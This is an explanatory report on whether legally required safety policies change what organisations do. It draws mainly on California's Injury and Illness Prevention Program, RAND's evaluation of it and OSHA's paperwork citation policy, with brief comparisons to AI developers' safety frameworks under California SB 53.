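# Do required, published and distributed internal safety policies change what organisations do?

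## What a required safety policy is and how it could change conduct

A required safety policy is a document that the law requires an organisation to keep, setting out how it will protect people from the dangers of its work. Workplace law has required such documents for decades. Britain's main statute dates from 1974, and California has required every employer to have one since 1991. Laws of 2025 and 2026 put a comparable duty on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Legislators who pass these laws expect an organisation with a policy to act differently from one without. There is much better evidence for workplaces than for AI on whether it does, and on whether a policy can protect anyone if the staff and the public never see it.

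Suppose two firms clean the insides of storage tanks and have the same written programme, the document in which an employer states how it finds, controls and communicates workplace hazards. The programme requires each crew to test the air before anyone climbs in and to leave one person outside. One firm keeps the document in an office binder. The other has trained every cleaner to follow it, including practice with the air meter. An inspector who reads both firms' documents will see no difference, but a cleaner sent to a tank full of bad air is far safer with the firm that did the training. If crews at the first firm never test the air, it has a paper programme, meaning a written programme that nobody carries out.

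### Five duties

A law on safety policies can impose up to five duties. It may require an organisation to write a policy, distribute it to the staff who must act on it (by handing it over, posting it or training them in it), and publish it, usually on a website, so that anyone outside can read it. It may also require the organisation to implement the policy, so that daily work matches the document, and to let a government inspector or private auditor verify it.

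Legislators have combined these duties in different ways. Section 2(3) of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires most employers to write a policy, revise it and bring it to the notice of all their employees, according to the UK Government's entry for *The Employers' Health and Safety Policy Statements (Exception) Regulations 1975*. California goes further. According to *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a guidance page on San Francisco's city website, every employer in the state must implement its written programme, which must cover communication and training, and keep a copy at the worksite.

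Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) describes a Massachusetts law that requires much less. Under the state's Toxic Use Reduction Act, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. They need not follow the plan, and the public cannot see it, because the state treats it as proprietary. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires more of plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. They must write operating procedures, make them available to the employees who work with the process, and undergo a compliance audit every three years. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to write, implement and publish their policies.

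Verification varies in strictness. Canadian regulators approve a fish processor's food safety plan before the firm can use it, while American regulators look at the plan when they visit. Private auditors help a government with a small budget check more firms, but Coglianese and Lazer expect these auditors to be at least slightly more lenient because the firms they audit pay them.

### How a policy could change conduct

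The simplest way a required policy could change conduct is by making managers plan, and a duty to write the policy is enough for that. A manager who has to list the hazards in a plant must look for them, and may find a precaution that pays for itself. Firms miss some of these savings because looking costs money and the return is uncertain. Massachusetts relies only on this effect. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning, though they were not required to. The figure is based on the firms' own reports, and some firms may have carried out only the cheapest projects.

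Staff can also learn what to do from a policy, but the employer needs to distribute it to them. Publishing it on the company's website is a poor substitute, because a tank cleaner could find the rules there only if he knew that they were there and that they applied to him. Distribution also varies in quality, and staff may learn nothing from being handed a forty-page document.

Once staff know the policy, they can hold managers to it. A cleaner whose supervisor wants to skip the air test can point to the page that requires one. This works only if the law requires organisations to implement the policy as well as distribute it. Under the Massachusetts arrangement, the supervisor could correctly reply that nobody has to follow the plan. The cleaner also needs some protection against losing his job, which legal duties about documents do not provide.

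A policy turns a general obligation to be safe into specific commitments that inspectors can check. Officials from the US Environmental Protection Agency and its state counterparts may arrive unannounced at a chemical plant to see whether it has a risk management plan and has followed it. For such checks to work, the organisation must have a duty to implement its policy and to let inspectors verify that it has. Inspectors could legally enforce a policy that no worker had read, though workers are unlikely to follow rules they have never seen.

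Neighbours, customers, journalists and rival firms can check whether an organisation follows its policy only if the organisation publishes it. They also need to know something about what the organisation does, so publication has more effect when inspectors or staff can report what happens inside. Massachusetts kept its plans confidential and so gave up any pressure that local communities might have applied.

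These duties can undermine each other. A firm that must obey whatever it writes has a reason to write little, and if it must also publish the document, it has a reason to write vaguely. Coglianese and Lazer think this problem is worst for hidden hazards. The law relies on the firm's expertise to find dangers that an inspector would miss, and the firm can leave those out of the plan most easily.

### Management-based regulation and decoupling

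Coglianese and Lazer use "management-based regulation" to mean rules that require an organisation to plan and manage its own risks but do not prescribe specific precautions. They contrast it with two older methods. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or a procedure, and work well when firms resemble one another and change slowly. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm choose how to achieve it. They work well when the government can measure the result cheaply.

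Their case for management-based regulation is strongest where no single set of precautions suits every site and safety is hard to measure. OSHA's rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug makers to wastewater plants, which need different precautions. A laboratory test can't show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are too rare to serve as a regular measure. The people who run each plant know far more than any official about what could go wrong there, so the government does better to require them to look for hazards, write down what they find and act on it. Managers and staff may also follow their own rules more willingly than rules from outside.

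Whether a firm will do this honestly depends on what it stands to gain. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, based on the known cost of planning, Cp, and the expected value, E(M), of the net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. After planning, it learns the actual gain or loss, M, and decides whether to proceed. The signs of E(M) and M determine what the law has to enforce.

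| Expected gain from planning, E(M) − Cp | Gain from carrying out the plan, M | What the law must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Nothing | Voluntary environmental management schemes |
| Negative | Positive | Planning | Massachusetts toxics law |
| Positive | Negative | Implementation | A firm that hoped for savings and found costs |
| Negative | Negative | Planning and implementation | Food safety plans |

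Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. They also show how enforcing only implementation can backfire. For example, a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $1 million saving has an expected gain of $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning.

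Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave reasons to expect little from formal plans of any kind. They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Safety programmes are among their examples. Organisations adopt them once laws, unions and public opinion treat them as normal. Having a programme makes an organisation more legitimate, which brings it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the programme works. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and an organisation that tried to align its work closely with them would mostly create a public record of its own inconsistency. The stable outcome is decoupling, where an organisation keeps its formal rules separate from what it does.

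In Meyer and Rowan's account, people in a decoupled organisation act in good faith and keep the work running through informal arrangements that the rules do not cover. A decoupled firm may therefore be quite safe because of these arrangements rather than its document. Meyer and Rowan also expect such organisations to keep inspection minimal and ceremonial, and outside bodies to avoid looking closely. Their theory implies that nearly every firm will have a written safety programme, that the documents will look alike, that practice will vary widely, and that a legal duty to add a document will leave injuries roughly unchanged.

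Both theories apply most strongly to organisations whose results outsiders find hard to judge. Coglianese and Lazer recommend mandatory planning for these organisations because other kinds of regulation fail, but Meyer and Rowan expect practice to decouple from the rules because nobody can readily see whether the rules work. Coglianese and Lazer largely concede this when they write that firms may go through the motions, and that officials who cannot prescribe precautions may also struggle to recognise good management. The remaining disagreement is over whether an enforcing agency can observe practice, and how much that would cost.

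American food regulation shows how hard it can be for inspectors to check companies' safety plans. From the late 1990s, it required meat, poultry and fish processors to analyse and control their own contamination hazards. Coglianese and Lazer report that federal inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and that in about half of the visits the product line they had chosen was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

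Those results look like decoupling, yet the prevalence of *Salmonella* in the department's meat samples fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. This is weak evidence that the plans worked, because the department also set *Salmonella* limits alongside the planning rule, and firms may have responded to those limits. The quality of inspection seems to matter in workplaces too. EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (2012) reported a RAND Corporation finding that California's programme can reduce injuries only if inspectors do more than review the document.

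### Why cause is hard to show

Comparing injuries at firms with good and poor written programmes does not show whether the programmes prevent injuries, because careful firms write better policies. A company whose managers worry about safety will probably have well-kept machines and experienced supervisors as well as a thorough document, and the document may have contributed nothing to its low injury rate.

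This problem is acute in studies of voluntary programmes. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found only a weak and inconsistent link between enrolment and injury rates. Firms that went on to complete action plans had up to 14% fewer lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases. This fits the view that implementation matters more than signing up, but these firms had chosen to do the work. The evaluators also warn that firms may have become better at handling claims, so that some injuries were no longer recorded as lost-time injuries.

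Even a sound result from firms that volunteer may not hold under a mandate. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, volunteers are mostly firms in the top row of the table, which expect to gain. A mandate also covers firms in the bottom row, which will do as little as the inspector allows.

Comparing the same firms before and after a law removes some of these differences but introduces others. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But many other New England states without a comparable programme also had better-than-average falls in emissions. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

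A policy's effect is also hard to judge at inspected firms, because inspectors often go where there has been an accident, a complaint or a high injury rate. Firms picked after a bad year tend to improve whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Imagine 300 identical firms that each have 2, 4 or 6 injuries in any year, with equal probability. In the first year, about 100 of them have 6. An inspector visits those 100 and orders each to write a safety programme, which it files and forgets. The next year these firms average about 4 injuries each, so their total falls by a third, from 600 to about 400, even though the programmes did nothing.

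Real firms differ in their underlying risk, so the spurious fall is usually smaller than in this example. A programme that admits firms only after a good year faces the opposite bias and will look worse than it is. A comparison group corrects both biases. If the inspector had visited a random 50 of the 100 bad-year firms, the other 50 would have improved just as much, showing that the visits did not cause the improvement.

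Studies of safety education vary widely in how well they guard against such errors. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a trial in Indian stone quarries that randomly assigned whole quarries to either eleven sessions of teaching and counselling or a single standard lesson. The reported reduction in injuries was 12% (95% confidence interval 3 to 21%). The review also lists a study of two Italian factories, with no comparison group, in which injury rates fell by 52% and 68% after a programme of feedback and problem solving. Study design may not explain the whole gap, because the factories and quarries also used different methods, but only the quarry trial had a way to distinguish the effect of the teaching from normal variation in injuries between years.

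AI developers' counterpart to the written programme is the frontier safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. We cannot judge whether these frameworks work from injury counts, partly because they address disasters that may never occur. California's definition of such a disaster includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The other reason is that the state's first annual summary of critical AI safety incidents is not due before January 2027.

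## California's Injury and Illness Prevention Program

California requires employers to have a written safety programme, called the Injury and Illness Prevention Program (IIPP). Inspectors from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, must check it in nearly every inspection, and they record each violation. Researchers can match those records to injury data and compare firms that violated the rule with firms that complied.

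Working for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012) carried out the first evaluation of the rule, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*. Their detailed estimates appear in an October 2011 draft of the same title (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), which RAND had not formally reviewed, so some figures may have changed before publication. The team could tell whether a firm complied only if an inspector had visited it, so their main tests cover inspected workplaces. They studied manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but not construction or farming, two of the most dangerous industries.

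### What section 3203 requires

The *Injury and Illness Prevention Program* rule is section 3203 of Title 8 of the California Code of Regulations. It requires every employer to "establish, implement and maintain" an effective written programme with seven elements. Cal/OSHA's *Enforcement of 8 CCR Section 3203* (1992), an internal policy numbered C-45A and revised in 2003, gives inspectors a sample test for each element. The table lists the elements and tests, how often inspectors cited each element between July 1991 and April 2007 in the industries that Mendeloff and colleagues studied, and what share of those violations they classed as serious.

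| Element | What the employer must do | What the inspector should find out | Citations | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name the person with authority over the programme | Do employees know who this is, and can they reach them? | 599 | 2.5% |
| Compliance | Have a system to ensure that employees work safely, such as recognition, retraining or discipline | Has the employer used it? | 470 | 10.3% |
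| Communication | Communicate about safety in a form all affected employees readily understand, and encourage them to report hazards without fear of reprisal | Do employees know how to raise a concern, and have they done so? | 263 | 5.4% |
| Hazard assessment | Inspect at the start, on a schedule and when new hazards appear | Do the inspections cover the hazards present? | 701 | 2.5% |
| Investigation | Investigate injuries and illnesses | Do the investigations establish the cause? | 492 | 2.5% |
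| Correction | Correct hazards promptly, according to their severity | Do the corrections remove the hazard? | No figure | No figure |
| Training | Train all staff at the start, then new staff, anyone with a new job and anyone facing a new hazard | Do workers understand the hazards better and work more safely? | 822 | 25.4% |

Inspectors also cited employers 9,508 times for violating the basic duty to have a written programme, and classed only 1.5% of those violations as serious. They cited employers about 3,500 times for violating the duty to keep records of inspections and training.

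The communication element is the closest that section 3203 comes to requiring employers to distribute their policy. An employer can meet it through meetings, training, notices, written messages, an anonymous reporting system or a joint committee of managers and workers. Staff must be able to understand the message, so an English notice would not be enough for a crew who read only Spanish. Employers with fewer than 10 staff may give their instructions orally. Inspectors cited violations of this element in roughly one inspection in 220. Cal/OSHA officials' comments to the RAND team suggest that the rate was low because inspectors seldom checked, rather than because nearly all employers communicated well.

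Until July 2020, section 3203 gave employees no right to read the programme. An employer could meet the communication duty with meetings and posters without showing anyone the document. An employee can now ask for a copy, and the employer must provide it free within five business days unless staff can already open it on a company website or server. The employer must tell staff about this right, and a union can ask on its members' behalf. But the employer need not hand over the records of what it did to carry out the programme. A worker can therefore read a promise to inspect a press every month without being able to see whether anyone inspected it. Section 3203 does not require the employer to make the programme public.

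Workers gained the right to see the written programme long after the period the RAND team studied. The team's evaluation therefore tests a duty to write a programme, communicate about safety and train staff, and it can't show whether workers are safer when they can read the document.

### How inspectors should check a programme

Under C-45A, inspectors must evaluate the programme in every inspection and document the result, though the review is narrower for some employers, such as those that passed within the last 180 days. Inspectors must at least interview a sample of employees and the members of any joint safety committee. They may also read records, walk round the site and question the employer. An employer with a complete document would still do badly on the sample tests if its staff could not say who ran the programme or how to report a hazard.

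Cal/OSHA treats an employer as having no operative programme if any of the seven elements is missing from the document or from practice. If inspectors also find a serious violation, that employer loses the fine reductions given for good faith and a clean history. A firm outside the high-hazard industries pays no fine for a first violation of section 3203 if it adopts, posts and carries out Cal/OSHA's model programme in good faith.

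The rules on counting violations give inspectors little reason to investigate in depth. An employer with no programme receives one citation. If a programme lacks four elements, the employer still receives a single citation listing all four, unless those violations are serious, repeated or wilful. Mendeloff and colleagues note that Cal/OSHA treats the number of inspections as an important measure of productivity. An inspector who spends an afternoon interviewing staff may therefore complete fewer inspections without issuing more citations.

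This counting rule also makes the citation data harder to interpret. The RAND team treated a citation for the basic duty as meaning that the employer had no written programme. One official told them, "You either have your piece of paper or you don't." But C-45A allows an inspector to cite the basic duty and list missing elements underneath, so some of these employers may have had a written programme that was incomplete. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *43 COR 40-7405* describes a construction employer whose programme had no procedures for identifying and correcting hazards and no provisions for training.

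The median fine for breaching the basic duty was about $140, and between 10 and 15% of employers cited paid nothing. Even in manufacturing, which Cal/OSHA inspected most intensively, the chance of an inspection in any year never exceeded 5%. A manufacturer without a programme therefore faced an expected fine of about $7 a year. Employers could also comply with little or no thought by buying a ready-made programme.

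### Statewide trends

If the mandate had made California's workplaces much safer, injuries there should have fallen relative to other states after 1991. Reported non-fatal injuries did fall faster in California than nationally after 1992. But California cut workers' compensation benefits in 1993, which gave injured workers less reason to file claims. The state also had an unusually deep recession, and injury rates tend to fall when firms hire fewer inexperienced workers. Mendeloff and colleagues therefore relied more on deaths, which are harder to leave unreported.

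They found no improvement in deaths that they could attribute to the rule. In construction, the sector with the most deaths, California's average fatality rate fell between 1986–90 and 1991–95, but the size of the drop ranked in the middle of the states with the most construction deaths. A federal count of deaths in all industries, which began in 1992, showed that California's rate rose relative to the rest of the country in the years just after the rule took effect and began to fall relative to it only after 1998.

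Both sides of a 1998 dispute over a national safety programme rule used the weaker non-fatal figures. OSHA pointed to the fall in California's injury rate and did not mention the benefit cuts. The Republican chair of a Senate committee asked why California, Hawaii and Washington, which all required safety programmes, had some of the country's highest injury rates. All three also had some of the country's lowest fatality rates, so their high injury rates may have reflected fuller reporting.

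Even a large fall in deaths at the firms that inspectors cited would not have shown in the state total, because there were so few of them. Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year and cited about 5% of those it inspected for a specific failing such as poor training. That is at most 500 workplaces, or one in 1,400. The flat trend in deaths does count against the idea that hundreds of thousands of uninspected employers became much safer because the law required them to write a programme.

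Inspections of workplaces that Cal/OSHA had not visited since the rule began also suggest that the law had little general effect. Inspectors found an average of 0.36 IIPP violations per first inspection in 1993 and 0.40 in 2006. If employers had been learning about the rule and complying, the number should have fallen. Even after the team controlled for workplace size, union presence and type of inspection, the odds of a citation for the basic duty rose by about 2% a year. But the team had no random survey of employers, so compliance could have improved among firms that inspectors never reached.

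Employers complied better with the paperwork requirements after an inspector had visited. The average number of IIPP violations fell from 0.37 in first inspections to 0.20 in second inspections, mainly because fewer employers lacked a written programme or records. The only specific failing that became less common was not naming a responsible person, which an employer can fix by adding a name to the document. The others did not, partly because later inspections more often followed an accident, when inspectors look harder. Even so, the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, since these employers produced the document without clearly changing what they did.

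### Injury records before inspection

The RAND team then tested whether firms with IIPP violations had worse safety records, and whether they improved after a citation. The team used three data sources because each had different gaps.

| Source | Measure | Sample for earlier records | Sample for change after citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA Data Initiative | Recordable injuries and illnesses in employers' logs, mostly at sites with more than 40 staff | 2,708 | 441 accident investigations and 475 other inspections |
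| Insurance rating bureau | Insured losses compared with the average for similar work, at single-site firms | 5,205 | None, because the measure changes slowly |
| Workers' compensation reports | Injuries reported to the state from 2001, with about a quarter of reports missing | 1,181 | 546 accident investigations and 778 other inspections |

If an effective programme prevents injuries, firms that violate the rule should have worse injury records than firms that comply. The team assumed that a violation found by an inspector had usually existed for a year or two. Accidents had prompted many of the inspections, so the team excluded the year of the inspection from the data in employers' logs and the month of the inspection from the workers' compensation reports.

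Firms cited for failings in training or accident investigation tended to have worse safety records. The strongest evidence came from the insurance data, where a firm whose losses were one standard deviation higher than another's had about 20% higher odds of a training citation and about 30% higher odds of a citation for failing to investigate accidents. Both associations were significant at the 1% level. In employers' logs, both failings were also associated with higher injury rates, although the result for accident investigation came from only 29 citations. The workers' compensation reports showed no significant association.

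Firms cited for breaching the basic duty had slightly better records than other firms in both the insurance data and the employers' logs, which would be odd if the document itself protected workers. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that small firms, which often lack a programme, also fail to report many of their injuries. Workplaces with fewer than 20 staff accounted for 55% of basic-duty citations but 26% of citations for specific failings. Underreporting is an incomplete explanation, because it should affect the insurance data least. Firms cited for the basic duty also looked more dangerous when inspected, with an average of 5.6 violations of all kinds, compared with 2.3 when inspectors did not cite that duty.

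Unionised workplaces also had 61% lower odds of a basic-duty citation and 26% lower odds of a citation for a specific failing, after the team accounted for workplace size and type of inspection. Unions may help staff hold managers to the programme, though they may also be more common at better-run firms.

None of these comparisons shows that poor programmes caused injuries. Inspectors may look harder for training failures at a site with a bad record, and careless managers may neglect both training and machinery.

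### Injury rates after a citation

The more direct test compared changes in injury rates at firms with and without each kind of citation. The team compared the year before the inspection with the two years after it when using employers' logs, and roughly the 12 months on either side when using workers' compensation reports. They analysed accident investigations separately because managers often pay more attention to safety after a serious accident, whether or not inspectors cite the firm. The results from other inspections are therefore more informative.

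The table shows the estimates from employers' logs. The draft gives them as changes in the logarithm of the injury rate, which the table converts to percentages. The p value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the citation had no effect.

| Violation cited | Change after other inspections | Change after accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to have a programme | +16% (0.26) | +9% (0.55) |
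| Any specific failing | −20% (0.07) | −10% (0.31) |
| Hazard assessment | +2% (0.98) | −48% (0.01) |
| Injury investigation | −24% (0.38) | −7% (0.83) |
| Training | −36% (0.08) | −24% (0.07) |

Injuries fell by about 20% relative to other inspected firms after citations for specific failings, but did not fall after citations for the basic duty. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reported the published result as a fall of at least 20% in the two years after inspection. The draft gives 22% in one place and 26% in another, but its coefficient of −0.22 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 20%. Its figures of 44% and 53% for training are also too high, since the training coefficient implies 36%.

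These estimates are imprecise. A p value of 0.07 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 37% to a rise of about 2%. For training, the interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 5%. Four of the ten estimates in the table have p values below 0.10, when chance alone would produce about one. However, the estimates are not independent, because training citations also count among the specific failings. The workers' compensation reports showed no effect of any kind of citation, but so many reports were missing that a real effect could have gone undetected.

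The difference between the two kinds of citation matters because inspectors mostly issued the kind that was not followed by improvement. Out of 10,000 inspections, inspectors would cite the IIPP in about 2,500. Of those, they would cite only the basic duty in roughly 1,700, missing records in about 400, and a specific failing in only about 500.

If each of those 500 workplaces had 100 staff and California's 2010 average of 3.7 recordable injuries per 100 workers, they would have 1,850 injuries a year in total, and a 20% fall would prevent 370. With 30 staff each, it would prevent about 110. The draft's own estimate, based on the higher figure of 26%, is 36 to 120 injuries prevented a year in the sectors studied, which had about 2,500 inspections a year. In Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), Mendeloff called the effects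 "real, but not very large".

That could still be worthwhile for each firm. EHS Today reported that most estimates of the value of preventing a work injury fell between $15,000 and $50,000. For a firm with 100 staff, preventing 0.74 injuries a year would be worth $11,000 to $37,000 a year. The RAND team did not estimate what compliance would cost the firm.

### Regression to the mean

Firms cited for specific failings had worse records before the inspection, so some might have improved anyway. Comparing them with other inspected firms removes any improvement that all inspected firms share. But the controls that Mendeloff and colleagues describe for this test do not include a firm's earlier injury rate, so the cited firms' worse records could still explain part of their improvement.

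Some of the results look like regression to the mean. Firms cited for the basic duty had better records than average, and their injuries then rose, although not significantly. Firms cited for specific failings had worse records, and their injuries fell. Chance would push both groups in these directions. The timing also suggests regression to the mean. In employers' logs, citations for specific failings were associated with a high injury rate in the year before the inspection, but adding the rate from the year before that did not improve the prediction. A firm with a lasting safety problem would usually have had high rates in both years.

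The cited firms' injury rates were not much higher than other firms', however, which limits how far they could fall by returning to the average. Each additional injury per 100 workers raised the odds of a citation for a specific failing by only about 1.4%. If inspectors cite 50 of 1,000 plants with 5 injuries per 100 workers, these odds imply that they will cite about 57 of 1,000 plants with 15. The cited plants would then average 10.3 injuries per 100 workers and the uncited plants 10.0. Even if that gap closed, injuries at the cited plants would fall by only about 3%. If the safer plants had a rate of 0 and the others 20, closing the gap would reduce injuries at the cited plants by about 12%.

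Regression to the mean therefore probably explains part of the 20% fall but not all of it. Chance could easily account for the rest, because even the original estimate was only marginally significant. The evidence for the training result is stronger. Firms cited for training had higher injury rates than other firms two years before the inspection, but their rates were not significantly higher in the year before, so the inspection did not clearly follow an unusually bad year. Their injuries also fell after both accident investigations and other inspections.

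The inspection itself could also have caused the improvement. Inspections that cited training found an average of 1.2 serious violations, compared with 0.4 in those that did not. The team controlled for serious violations of other rules and for penalties, but they could not measure how thorough each inspector was. A thorough inspector might find a training failure and also persuade managers to fix other problems.

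### Did inspectors ask only for the document?

Mendeloff and colleagues blame the small overall effect mainly on weak checking. They interviewed seven senior Cal/OSHA officials, who believed many inspectors made little effort to find out whether programmes worked. The agency's director for most of the 2000s said inspectors relied too heavily on checking that a written programme existed.

The inspection records support these officials. Fifty-eight per cent of IIPP violations concerned the basic duty, which is the easiest to check. Inspections also did not get longer between 1990 and early 2007, although interviewing workers about a programme and reviewing its records should take time. Cal/OSHA's leaders explained this differently, saying that good records can help an inspector find problems faster.

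Inspectors also differed widely in how many IIPP violations they found. Among those with more than 30 inspections outside construction, an inspector at the 10th percentile found 0.22 per inspection and one at the 90th percentile found 0.65. Some may have visited worse firms, but Mendeloff and colleagues think inspectors either received different guidance or relied heavily on their own judgement.

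The odds of a citation for a specific failing were three times as high in an accident investigation as in a planned inspection, while the odds of a basic-duty citation were half as high. Firms that have accidents may have worse programmes. But Cal/OSHA staff told the team that inspectors feel more pressure to find violations after a serious injury and may probe more deeply. If they do, planned inspections missed failures that inspectors could have found.

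It is much less certain that better checking would have prevented many more injuries. That depends on whether the firms whose failings inspectors missed would have responded as well as the firms whose failings they found. The missed failings may have been milder, or the firms less willing to change. No one has tested this, for example by randomly assigning some inspectors to interview workers and others to read only the document.

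The RAND team recommended that inspectors keep looking for specific hazards, such as unguarded machines, and ask managers how their programme had allowed each one to arise. A missing guard is evidence that hazard assessment or correction has failed, so the inspector does not have to judge the programme's quality in the abstract. The team acknowledged that such inspections would probably take longer, so Cal/OSHA would carry out fewer.

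### Enforcement since 2019

The California State Auditor (2025), in *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health*, found that checks were still weak. The auditor reviewed 60 Cal/OSHA case files from the financial years 2019–20 to 2023–24. When staff did inspect workplaces, they did not consistently document effective reviews of employers' IIPPs, and the auditor questioned whether they had missed violations. The files also lacked detailed notes from interviews with workers.

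When a note is missing, Cal/OSHA cannot show whether the inspector followed C-45A, which makes interviews the minimum and requires a written result, though the inspector may still have done the interview. The sample was also small, and the auditor examined files rather than injuries. Even so, the findings agree closely with what senior officials had told the RAND team more than a decade earlier.

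Many complaints never lead to an inspection. Cal/OSHA received 12,276 complaints in 2023–24, and about 8,900 were of a kind it generally handles by sending the employer a letter. The employer then investigates the allegation and reports back, so no inspector visits to ask staff what they know about the programme. The auditor examined 30 complaints that Cal/OSHA had not inspected and questioned the decision in nine. When Cal/OSHA handled a complaint by letter, it often closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had dealt with every alleged hazard.

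The inspection files also often lacked evidence that employers had corrected their violations. In the RAND study, Mendeloff and colleagues assumed that cited firms came into compliance, because follow-up inspections had found compliance rates above 90%. If fewer firms now correct their violations, a citation today may prevent fewer injuries than their estimates suggest.

The auditor attributed many of these problems to understaffing and poor procedures. In 2023–24, 32% of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant, and the rate was higher in its enforcement branch. Nearly all of the 24 regional and district managers interviewed said they would have carried out more inspections, and more thorough ones, with enough staff. Many of the agency's policies had been out of date for years. Under the 2003 revision of C-45A, for instance, inspectors should look for three years of records from larger employers, although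 section 3203 requires only one. The revision also predates employees' right to see the programme.

Most failures to have a programme are general violations, for which the starting penalty is $1,000 to $2,000. Cal/OSHA can reduce this for small employers and for prompt correction. The penalty for a serious violation starts at $18,000, so inspectors can impose a much larger fine if they establish that a training failure could realistically kill or badly injure someone than if they find only that the document is missing.

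The auditor recommended that Cal/OSHA update its policies, modernise its procedures and hire more staff. Cal/OSHA's parent agency, the Department of Industrial Relations, indicated that it would implement them.

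## How US and British workplace law treats a policy that workers have not been told about

Most citations that California's inspectors issue under the IIPP rule are for having no written programme, and injuries did not fall after those citations. Federal OSHA has no general rule like California's, but many of its standards require a written programme for a particular hazard, such as toxic chemicals or machines that could start up during repairs. It tells its inspectors to take a missing document much less seriously, and does not normally fine an employer that protects its workers properly and lacks only the document. In Britain, most employers must tell staff about their safety policy, and failing to do so breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt.

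Regulations and court decisions show what the law punishes, but not whether this makes workers safer. A study of OSHA's press releases measures firms' conduct, though it concerns publishing violations rather than policies.

### How OSHA treats a missing document

OSHA's *Citation Policy for Paperwork and Written Program Requirement Violations* (1995), now numbered CPL 02-00-111, covers missing or deficient documents where a standard requires the employer to write a plan or to certify in writing that it has done something. It does not apply to wilful violations. OSHA issued the directive because it thought that citations for minor technical failings were taking up resources it needed for its main work. Inspectors therefore have to find out how the employer protects its workers, and the outcome depends mainly on what they find.

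| What the inspector finds | Normal outcome |
|---|---|
| The employer has failed, or is likely to fail, to take required precautions in a way related to the gap in its plan, and workers face a risk of serious harm | A serious citation with a fine |
| The employer takes the right precautions, and the gap is unlikely to change that | A less serious citation with no fine, help with writing a plan, and a warning about future penalties |
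| The employer never assessed a hazard, but the hazard is absent and nobody could reasonably expect it to arise | No citation |
| The employer did everything the standard requires except certify it in writing | No citation, but a warning about future penalties |

OSHA can fine an employer for a mistake in a document if workers who follow the document could be injured. For example, before servicing a machine, workers must cut off its energy supply and lock it off so that nobody can restart it. If the employer's written procedure wrongly tells them to rely on the machine's control circuits, OSHA normally issues a citation with a fine. But an employer receives no citation if it correctly assesses which protective equipment its staff need and provides it, but forgets to certify the assessment.

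The inspector's hardest task is to predict what the employer will do in future. If an experienced supervisor makes sure that everyone in a plant follows the right unwritten procedure, workers are safe today but may not be after she retires. The firm could receive a serious citation with a fine or a lesser one without a fine, depending on how likely the inspector thinks it is that workers will be in danger once she leaves. OSHA leaves the decision to inspectors' professional judgement.

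In its example about hazardous chemicals, OSHA puts much more weight on informing workers than on having a written programme. Two workshops might clean metal parts with the same toxic solvent, both without a written programme. If the first labels its containers, keeps a list of its chemicals and a safety data sheet for each, and trains its staff, the inspector records the missing programme as "de minimis", meaning too minor to cite. If nobody at the second has told the workers how to handle the solvent safely, the inspector cites the firm for the missing programme and the missing training in one combined item.

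Suppose a third workshop has an excellent written programme that no worker has heard of. The directive does not apply, because the document is not deficient, but the inspector can still cite the firm for failing to train its staff. The citation would also be one item. The danger to workers is the same as in the second workshop, so the fine would probably be similar, and the document would have gained the employer almost nothing.

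OSHA amended the directive in October 2015 to match changes to its chemical rule, but it did not alter the enforcement policy and does not appear to have withdrawn the directive. States that run their own safety agencies may adopt a different policy. California, for example, requires inspectors to review the programme in nearly every inspection. Minnesota's agency, MNOSHA, copied the federal principles for written plans almost word for word in *Paperwork and Written Program Violations* (2015), which it reissued in 2022.

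Minnesota is more lenient than federal OSHA about the poster that tells workers their legal rights, which resembles the notice that AI developers must give their staff under SB 53. Both agencies normally just give the employer a copy and tell it to put the poster up. Federal inspectors may cite an employer that has consistently disregarded its duties if its workers do not know their rights or if OSHA has raised the poster with it before, whereas Minnesota's inspectors need both conditions to be met.

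The directive sets no amounts, so changes to OSHA's fines affect what a firm pays but not whether an inspector should cite it. In July 2025 the US Department of Labor extended a 70% reduction in fines from firms with up to 10 employees to those with up to 25. The maximum fine for a serious violation was then $16,550, so a firm with 25 employees facing the maximum would pay $4,965. The department also introduced a 15% reduction for employers that fix a hazard quickly. Neither change affects a firm whose only failing is a missing document, because it would not have been fined anyway.

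### Where telling workers is itself the duty

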